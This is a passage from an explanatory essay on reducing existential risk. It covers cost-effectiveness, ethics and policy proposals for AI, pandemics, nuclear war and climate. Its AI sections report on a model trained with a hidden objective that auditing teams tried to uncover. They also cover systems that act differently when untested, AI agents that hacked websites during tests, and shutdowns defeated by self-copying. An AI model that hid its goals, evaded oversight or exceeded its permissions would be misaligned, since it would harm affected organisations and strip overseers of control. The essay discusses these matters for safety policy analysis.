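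The essay's best point is that a modest chance of lasting safety, which it suggests could be 5% or 10%, is enough to make reducing this century's risk very valuable. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and a 95% chance that it stays at 1 in 6, halving this century's risk adds about 42 centuries of survival on average, nearly all of them from the 5% chance. A reader asked why that chance shouldn't be 0.5%, which would reduce the gain to less than five centuries, and the essay's author admitted that 5% was a subjective judgement.

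The essay also objects to assuming a single constant risk when the true risk is unknown. At 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01% a year, it has a 37% chance. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the value of removing a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point. It doesn't raise the value of halving the risk in Thorstad's simple model, where halving is worth half a century at any constant rate.

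### People who might never exist

Many philosophers reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, making people happy is good, but creating happy people has little or no value. *Ethics of existential risk* cites Jan Narveson, who argued in 1973 that people who might never exist don't matter morally. On that view, the calculation should exclude nearly all of Sagan's 500 trillion people.

Extinction would still kill everyone alive, so the estimates for present people hold despite this objection. Lewis thinks reducing existential risk is probably not the best use of money on a person-affecting view, but is still a good one. He adds that people who are unsure which view is right should give reducing the risk more weight than they would if one of the views made it worthless.

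The timing of a disaster matters more on some person-affecting views than on others. If only people alive now count, preventing a disaster in 2100 is worth much less than preventing one next year, because most of those people will have died by 2100 anyway. Other views count everyone who will be alive when disaster strikes, including people not yet born. On these views, someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms the people it kills. Both kinds of view give much less weight to a disaster that leaves everyone alive but unable to have children than to one that kills everyone.

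### What if the future is bad?

On the total view, saving future generations is good only if their lives are good overall. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* describes an argument that no amount of happiness could justify some amounts of suffering. On that argument, a future with trillions of happy people could be worse than no future at all. Milder doubts can also reduce the expected benefit. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to be good.

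Animals make the question harder because they far outnumber people. 80,000 Hours says well over 30 billion may be living in terrible conditions on factory farms each year. But the dissenting essay suggests that wild animals may also have bad lives on average, and that humans may lower total suffering by reducing their numbers. If so, human extinction could make things worse for animals.

80,000 Hours expects the future to be good because people want it to be and have extended their moral concern to more groups over time. It also argues that extinction can't be undone, whereas survivors could study the question for longer before deciding how large civilisation should be. That is a good reason to avoid extinction if future people will be free and reasonably wise, but not if they will live under a permanent tyranny, because they couldn't act on what they learned. People who fear such a future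 have more reason to prevent it than to prevent extinction.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying a vast number of lives by a tiny probability can make almost any project look worthwhile. If 500 trillion lives are at stake, a $1 million project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 500 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, which is cheaper than the malaria charity. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, the cost is $2 million per life. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart, so the calculation is no help in deciding whether to fund the project.

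Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean giving too much weight to small chances of astronomical gains. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, raises this worry about claims that human survival might have infinite value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a 5 or 10% chance of lasting safety isn't tiny. But that is the chance that humanity has a long future, and a particular project's chance of securing one can be much smaller. Lewis estimates that spending $1 billion has only about a one in a million chance of preventing extinction.

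Public safety measures often rely on small chances. A single seat belt will probably never save anyone, but so many people wear them that governments can be sure they save lives. Extinction can happen only once, so there is no similar average to rely on. If Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, there is a 99.9% chance that it won't be what prevents a disaster. Some people may reasonably prefer a charity that is almost certain to help somebody. But a government that applied that preference to every rare disaster would never have paid to search for asteroids.

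### Does the money work?

The estimates for present people differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much money can reduce the risk. The table counts lives saved anywhere in the world, without discounting. For Shulman and Thornley's estimate, it counts only the minimum of five billion deaths.

| Estimate | Spending | Fall in risk, percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
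| 80,000 Hours | $100 billion | 1 | $1,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $400 billion | 0.5 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion | 0.1 | $80,000 |
| Lewis | $100 billion | 0.01 | $300,000 |

All four estimates of risk reduction are judgements. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about our own. They think it plausible that the programme would prevent a disaster in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that GiveWell's malaria estimate is far better researched than its own "informed guess".

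The first billion dollars may also do much more good than the hundredth billion, because people can fund the most promising work first. A large programme's average effect per dollar could therefore understate the value of a small addition to a neglected field and overstate the value of a large addition to a crowded one.

Some spending could increase the risk. A method for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Large asteroids rarely come close enough to be a threat, so Ord thinks developing this technology would probably do more harm than good.

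## What is proposed against each of the main risks?

Proposals to reduce existential risk act at different points in the chain of events that leads to disaster. An AI law might stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, whereas an air filter can only slow a virus that is already spreading. The filter is also easier to evaluate, because engineers can measure how many particles it removes, while nobody can count the times a law prevented people from losing control of AI.

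### AI: safer systems

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If they succeeded, they would prevent the second step in the usual argument for AI risk, in which systems acquire goals nobody wanted. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a system to learn why it behaves as it does, so that developers might notice a dangerous goal before the system acts on it.

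There is some evidence that this can work. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not, but it could only use the model as a customer would, without seeing its inner workings or training data. All the teams knew they were looking for a problem, however, and a more capable system might hide its goals better.

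Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, thinks oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that advocates worry AI systems are doing more work on their own while revealing less about their reasoning. Partly successful methods of controlling AI could also be dangerous if they made companies confident enough to build systems that those methods couldn't control.

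In 2024 Ord suggested two ways to avoid part of the problem. Companies could first build very capable systems that don't act as agents and use them to help make agents safe, or governments could ban advanced agents and still benefit from other kinds of AI. Both options are harder now that companies sell agents and customers rely on them.

### AI: independent testing

Testing is meant to catch a dangerous AI system before its developer releases it. Evaluators check, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. If it can, the developer can fix the model, restrict it or decide not to release it.

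On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that problems are fixed.

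The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or standard testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that its measures could later become law, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The administration has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due in about February 2027.

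A standard test would make companies easier to compare, but it could cause every auditor to miss the same dangers. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of noticing that a system is dangerous. A second, equally good auditor would cut the chance of missing the danger from 20% to 4% if their mistakes were independent. The chance would stay at 20% if both made the same mistakes because they relied on the same flawed test.

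Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe, because the system may behave differently when it has more power or recognises that nobody is testing it. Tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test in the summer of 2026. There is no direct evidence yet that outside audits make a permanent loss of control less likely.

### AI: legal duties

Laws can require safety measures from companies that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine them in August 2026.

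In the United States, some states have acted before Congress. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A similar law in New York is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws mainly require disclosure, which helps officials notice a danger but doesn't necessarily give them the power to stop it.

Several federal proposals would go further. The table is based on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

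| Proposal | What it would do | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House since June |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public | In both houses since September |
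| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Planned |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban models that can design more capable models until safeguards are in place; punish employees who disable safeguards | Planned |

An emergency order helps only if officials learn of the danger in time, and a shutdown might fail if the system has already copied itself elsewhere. The proposed ban on superintelligence lists several criteria for what counts as superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. If meeting just one were enough, the ban might cover agents that already exist.

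*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump, who dislikes anything that might hinder the industry, could veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, so if every senator voted, Democrats would need at least 11 more votes in the Senate.

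Democrats and Republicans have both supported the FRONTIER Act, but that may not last. Lau and colleagues report that a Democrat, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. By the end of November, her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

### AI: slowing development

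Slowing AI development would delay the arrival of systems that outperform humans at most tasks, leaving more time for safety research and legislation. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and global cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. But the Associated Press notes that it is unclear how much government oversight the companies would accept.

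Others want to halt all development of the most advanced AI. At the start of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign of at least $1 million for such a halt. It copied the idea from the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, and argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The public may be sympathetic, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, though not all of them would necessarily support a halt.

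The main objection to pausing AI development is that rivals would carry on. If a company with a six-month lead paused for a year, a competitor that kept working would end up six months ahead. Companies might also keep buying chips during a pause and train much larger systems as soon as it ended, so progress would jump and some of the extra time would be lost. A pause therefore needs wide participation, and rules that cover computing power as well as finished models.

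The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's AI development. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from getting around these limits by renting the chips in other countries. Export controls could preserve an American lead, which a cautious developer might use to slow down. But they also give China more reason to make its own chips, and they do not require American companies to be cautious.

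### AI: talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would weaken the argument that one must race because the other won't stop. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

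The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. The scenario is plausible, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. But before the leaders met again in November, observers were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer the call.

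At that meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that a human should always be involved in launching major military operations, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general, with Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. If both countries kept to Bessent's version, AI could not start a war by itself, but neither country could easily check whether a human or an AI had made a decision in the other's command centre. The agreement would also leave companies free to develop more powerful systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

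### Pandemics: screening DNA orders

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires physical genetic material, which laboratories usually buy from specialist companies. In 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* bought segments of smallpox DNA by mail order, according to 80,000 Hours. Screening these orders is meant to stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical pathogen. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

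Many large companies screen DNA orders voluntarily. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening compulsory. By November there was a federal policy, but it covered only federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening. Britain has only issued guidance so far, though ministers were considering a law in August, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

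Comparing DNA orders with a list of known pathogens may not be enough, because AI could help design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything on the list. The American standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require companies to look for sequences that could do harm, whether or not they resemble known ones. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained less than two weeks before the deadline that the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is also much harder than checking whether a sequence matches a known one.

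The most serious objection to screening is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random would then have a 72% chance of stopping it, but the chance that three chosen at random would all stop it is only 37%. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Suppliers could improve the odds by reporting suspicious orders, so that the first refusal sets off an investigation.

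About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so an American screening law would leave a large gap. But Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, even without a treaty. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour.

Screening is unusual among these measures because investigators can test it by placing realistic orders and counting how many companies notice. But these tests can't show how often screening would stop a determined attacker.

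### Pandemics: oversight of dangerous research

Oversight is meant to prevent accidents with pathogens that scientists have made deadlier or more contagious. A committee can review an experiment before it begins and then require a more secure laboratory or refuse permission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous research of this kind until they had a new policy. Suspending federal funding doesn't stop research that other governments or private companies pay for.

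The risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used put the chance of American research accidentally causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. If such a pandemic cost the United States as much as Covid-19, which one estimate put at $16 trillion, the expected cost would be between $320 million and $16 billion a year. The worldwide cost would be higher. Supporters of the research say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Those benefits might well justify the risk at the bottom of the range, but they would have to be very large to justify it at the top. Nobody has measured how much risk a review committee removes.

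### Pandemics: defences against any pathogen

Screening and research rules can fail, and neither prevents natural outbreaks. Ord is enthusiastic about defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Someone could design a virus to evade existing vaccines and tests, but a filter removes airborne particles whatever they contain. Such defences also reduce everyday illnesses like flu, require little effort from the public and are hard to misuse, whereas better knowledge of how viruses become contagious could help attackers as well as defenders.

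Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Doctors could use it when they can't explain a patient's illness. Ord thinks it would have shown Chinese doctors in 2019 that they were dealing with a new relative of the SARS virus. Laboratories could also test wastewater or airport air for an unfamiliar sequence whose quantity keeps growing exponentially. This might reveal an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill.

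Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak noticed 15 days sooner would be 32 times smaller when found. That only helps if officials act on the warning, and surveillance that covers few places could easily miss the start of an outbreak.

Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light work later, by stopping infected people from infecting others. Ord was impressed by how little Covid spread on aeroplanes, even among people sitting near someone infected, and he credits much of this to the planes' air filters. He also mentions a newer type of ultraviolet light that seems to kill germs without much harm to skin or eyes. The aeroplane example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well filters would work in schools, homes or crowded offices.

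Even good equipment in many buildings might not stop a pandemic by itself. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, half of all infections happen in buildings with the equipment, and it prevents 80% of those. Each person would then infect 1.8 others, so the outbreak would still grow. But in the tenth round of infection, one original case would lead to about 360 new cases instead of 59,000. The delay could give scientists time to make a vaccine.

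Vaccines could then end the pandemic by making enough people immune. The Covid vaccines are the strongest evidence that a faster response is possible, because they took about a year when experts had expected at least a couple. But a vaccine has to match its pathogen, and people have to make and distribute billions of doses. Even a year would be a very long time to wait during an outbreak much deadlier than Covid.

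### Pandemics: the WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. It was still not in force in late 2026 because countries had put off its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) explains that the annex would ensure rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Faster sharing would shorten the time between the first cases and a vaccine.

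The dispute is about what countries get in return for their samples. TARDE's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias* reports that some countries secured more vaccine doses than they needed during Covid while others waited, which the WHO's director-general says led to deaths and prolonged the pandemic. African countries therefore want to keep control of their materials and data. Under their proposal, described in UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, a manufacturer would have to sign one agreement with a country or regional centre to get access, and another with the WHO to share the benefits. This would give poorer countries more bargaining power, but negotiating contracts could slow research when it is most urgent.

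Negotiators reported significant progress in November 2026 and planned three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They hope to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly. Countries would still have to ratify the treaty after that. There can be no direct evidence of its effect until it is in force and an outbreak tests it. Publishing genetic sequences quickly could also help someone who wants to build a pathogen, which is another reason to screen DNA orders.

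### Nuclear war: smaller arsenals and a new treaty

Arms reduction limits the damage a nuclear war could do, because fewer warheads would destroy fewer cities and put less soot into the stratosphere. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, so governments can make deep cuts.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. A successor would have to set limits that both governments accept and let each check that the other is complying. Ord says outside experts and campaigners helped persuade the US government to create New START, but many had to leave the field after its largest private funder withdrew. He thought campaigners might be able to keep the increase in arsenals mild rather than dramatic.

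Cuts may also weaken deterrence. If a country had so few weapons that an enemy could destroy them all in a surprise attack, the enemy might be more tempted to try. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, 5.3 billion people lacked food two years after a war with 4,400 warheads, compared with 2.5 billion after a war with 500. By that rough comparison, such a cut would still prevent deaths on average unless it more than doubled the chance of war. Nobody has good evidence on how much it would change that chance. Even a cut of almost 90% could leave enough weapons to cause an enormous famine, if the high estimates of soot are right.

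### Nuclear war: more time and better communication

Several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a false alarm could start a war before anyone discovered the mistake. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* suggests, among other policy ideas, taking American land-based missiles off "launch on warning", the option of firing them when sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has landed. A false alarm would then not lead directly to retaliation.

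The objection is that an attack could destroy missiles that stayed in their silos. The United States could still retaliate with its submarine missiles, which are much harder to find. A country without such a force would take a bigger risk by waiting. Preparing missiles for launch during a crisis could also alarm the other side. The false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 shows that extra time could matter, but not how much it would reduce the risk.

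Crisis communication lets leaders or military officers explain an accident before the other side responds to it. A working group of American and Chinese defence officials on crisis communication held its first meeting in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The officials were preparing a memorandum on preventing and handling crises, but the American side gave no details of any specific agreement.

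These channels tend to close when relations are bad. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it afterwards. A hotline also cannot prevent a war that one side has decided to start.

### Climate change

Emission cuts act at the first step, by keeping carbon dioxide out of the air. They matter most if the climate is unusually sensitive. Under the rough formula for eventual warming, keeping carbon dioxide at 500 parts per million instead of 560 would avoid about 0.5°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C, and about 0.8°C if it is 5°C.

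Emissions are already well below the worst scenario, which is good evidence that people can influence them. But cutting emissions is expensive, and its effect on the chance of a permanent collapse is unknown. Someone who cared only about existential risk might therefore spend additional money elsewhere, though the other harms from warming are reason enough to reduce emissions.

Research on the worst cases is much cheaper. Governments could use it to judge whether a danger such as the break-up of low clouds deserves a faster response, though the research itself doesn't cool the planet. Its results could also be reassuring, as the narrower estimates of climate sensitivity were. The objection is that models of such extreme conditions may stay too uncertain to guide decisions.

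### Comparing the evidence

The evidence for each of these measures is less direct than for the asteroid search, where astronomers can count what they have found. The table lists the best evidence for each measure and the most important unanswered question about it.

| Measure | Best evidence of effect | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts | Emissions are below the worst scenario | How much does this reduce the chance of permanent collapse? |
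| Faster vaccines | Several Covid vaccines within a year | Would they arrive in time for a much deadlier virus? |
| Smaller arsenals | Large past cuts; simulations linking warheads to famine | Do cuts make war more likely? |
| DNA screening | Test orders can measure detection | Can it stop a buyer who tries many suppliers? |
| Filtration and ultraviolet light | Little Covid transmission on aeroplanes | How much would they slow a severe pandemic? |
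| Sequencing-based surveillance | It can identify unfamiliar organisms | Would officials find an outbreak and act early enough? |
| Alignment and interpretability | Three of four teams found a planted objective | Would this work on a system more capable than its auditors? |
| Longer decision times and hotlines | Past false alarms and misunderstandings | How many wars would they prevent? |
| Oversight of dangerous research | No direct evidence | How many accidents do reviews prevent? |
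| AI audits and legal duties | No direct evidence | Do they stop dangerous systems? |
| Slowing AI development | No direct evidence | Would rivals slow down, and would people use the time well? |

The evidence is weakest for several of the measures against AI, the top risk in most rankings, partly because they are so new. Small, cheap trials could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could hide known faults in AI systems and see how many each auditor finds, much as investigators can send test orders to DNA companies. Governments could also rehearse an AI incident and time how long a report takes to reach the right official. A small trial could not settle whether to slow down AI development, because the result depends on how rival companies and countries respond to a real pause.

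## What would protect against several risks at once?

Several disasters could end humanity in the same way, so one measure can sometimes protect against all of them. For example, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ways to produce food without sunlight would help after any of the three.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The table shows how four of the paper's examples could get past all three layers.

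| Disaster | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it threatens the last survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | On purpose | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
| A large asteroid hits the Earth | Naturally | Its effects are global from the start | Crops fail |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war | By accident | A few people can launch many weapons | Crops fail |
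| An AI system unexpectedly becomes very powerful | Nobody foresees the danger | One technical advance is enough | It seeks them out |

People can respond to a virus at many points as it spreads, and acting early helps most. Response plans also have to remain usable during the disaster. For example, people can't rely on a plan for a power cut if the only copy is on a computer.

The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is the product of three probabilities:

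P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, if prevention has) × P(resilience fails, if both have)

Suppose the failure rates are 20% for prevention, 90% for response and 5% for resilience. Multiplied together, these give a 0.9% chance of extinction. Response is the weakest layer, but lowering its failure rate by ten percentage points, to 80%, only reduces the chance of extinction to 0.8%. Lowering prevention's failure rate by the same ten points would halve the chance of extinction to 0.45%, as would lowering resilience's failure rate by 2.5 points.

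Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times with the money available. For example, hardly anything could stop the effects of a large asteroid impact from becoming global, so the money should go to deflection and food supplies. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should normally cover all three layers, but a small budget may be better spent on one.

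The formula leaves out side effects. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also disable the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted there after a terrorist attack at another airport, and the congestion meant controllers couldn't keep taxiing planes off the runway.

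### Food, seeds and refuges

Storing enough food for a long period without harvests would be very expensive. A person needs roughly 220 kg of grain a year, so eight billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, one year's supply would cost about $440 billion before storage costs, and a nuclear winter could last about ten years.

The alternative is to prepare to produce food without normal sunlight, for example by growing mushrooms on dead wood or bacteria that feed on natural gas. 80,000 Hours considers this more neglected than building shelters and perhaps much cheaper, but gives no cost estimate. As an illustration, I invented a programme that costs $1 billion and would save 1% of the 5.3 billion people left without food in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. If the chance of such a war were 1%, also an invented figure, the programme would save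 530,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,900 each, which is a quarter of GiveWell's 2017 figure for malaria. The real result would depend on whether factories and transport still worked after the disaster, and on whether countries shared the food.

Seed stores would help survivors farm again once the climate recovered, but would not feed them until then. The Global Seed Vault, in the Arctic, keeps frozen seeds of many important crops so that a disaster is less likely to wipe out a species. Meltwater has already got into its entrance tunnel. Stores of practical knowledge could help people rebuild industry, though nobody knows whether missing knowledge would be the main obstacle.

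Refuges are meant to keep a small group alive if everyone else dies. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and occupied at all times. Permanent occupation matters because people who rushed in after an alarm could bring in a slow-acting virus. The researcher Nick Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection.

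| Measure | Could help after | Would do little against |
|---|---|---|
| Food produced without sunlight | Nuclear winter, asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption | Pandemics, hostile AI |
| Seed and knowledge stores | Any collapse with enough survivors to rebuild | Anything that kills everyone |
| Refuges | Pandemics, and temporary loss of harvests | Hostile AI, or lasting damage to the whole environment |

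Refuges do little against AI, the risk that most rankings put first, because a hostile AI could look for them. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimates for nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to a 0.09% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for AI. Even refuges that worked perfectly against everything except AI would remove only about a fifth of the combined risk from these four causes.

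### Governments and future generations

A national risk assessment lets officials compare dangers that separate departments normally handle. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent tyranny would not count.

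The research organisation RAND produced the first assessment (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND reports in its summary that the overall risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade, though not because of asteroids, comets or supervolcanoes.

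An assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it. When Congress was considering an earlier version of the bill, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued that officials would also have to keep updating and testing their plans. FEMA has since lost some of its capacity to do this. Its workforce fell from 25,134 in the 2025 fiscal year to 20,968 in April 2026, and it withdrew its strategic plan, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. The congressional auditor, GAO, recommended a proper study of the agency's staffing needs. The Department of Homeland Security agreed, but said FEMA would wait for the outlines of a new strategic plan. These cuts make good preparation harder, though they don't show how much of the 2022 Act officials have carried out.

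In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted the Pact for the Future, which mentions existential risks, and a Declaration on Future Generations. Neither is a treaty, so countries don't have to change their laws or budgets.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that giving future generations a stronger political voice is one way to help countries cooperate. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments create a senior post for identifying and responding to existential risks. Such an official could warn ministers about dangers that won't affect the next election. But ministers can ignore advice, and a representative whom future people can't choose or dismiss might promote other causes in their name.

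Governments could also punish people who create or hide catastrophic risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that this can backfire, because fear of blame can lead people to conceal a danger. Penalties work better when inspectors are likely to discover the danger.

### Protective technology first

Governments and funders can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink (2024) recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that defend against it, make other technologies safer or replace dangerous ones. An earlier version of the paper, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, called this "differential technology development".

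Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2030 and a defence against it in 2040, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 0.5% a year. The total risk is 4.9%. Bringing the defence forward to 2035 lowers it to 2.5%, and delaying the dangerous technology until 2033 as well lowers it to 1%.

The idea is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities to defend themselves, hoping to make aggression impractical. A modern example is low-emission energy, which governments have promoted to replace fossil fuels.

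The strategy requires people to predict a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandbrink concludes that both are sometimes possible. Prediction is hard when the same discovery can help both attackers and defenders, as with methods for deflecting asteroids. Delaying a technology also tends to fail if rivals keep developing it, but a funder can speed up a vaccine or an air filter without anyone else's agreement.

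### Would faster growth make humanity safer?

Some economists argue that people worried about existential risk should usually want faster progress in all areas of technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument.

Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and that it rises before eventually falling towards zero. Humanity has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach the safe ones, so moving faster reduces the time spent in danger. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 22% if the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and 12% if it lasts 25. If humanity stopped at a level where the risk is above zero, catastrophe would be certain eventually. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long if people then went through the same nuclear standoffs again.

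This argument doesn't explain why the risk should ever fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that richer people will pay more for safety. In their main model, two conditions have to hold for humanity to have any chance of long-term survival:

1. If people kept their consumption constant and devoted all additional output to safety, the risk would fall.
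2. Each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the last one did.

If the second condition fails, people keep finding extra consumption too attractive to give up, and catastrophe eventually happens even under the policy they consider best.

In one simulation, existential risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. Immediately advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their programme, which would cost less than $400 billion, to lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. The two figures measure different outcomes, but raising $400 billion would be far easier than advancing all the world's technology by ten years.

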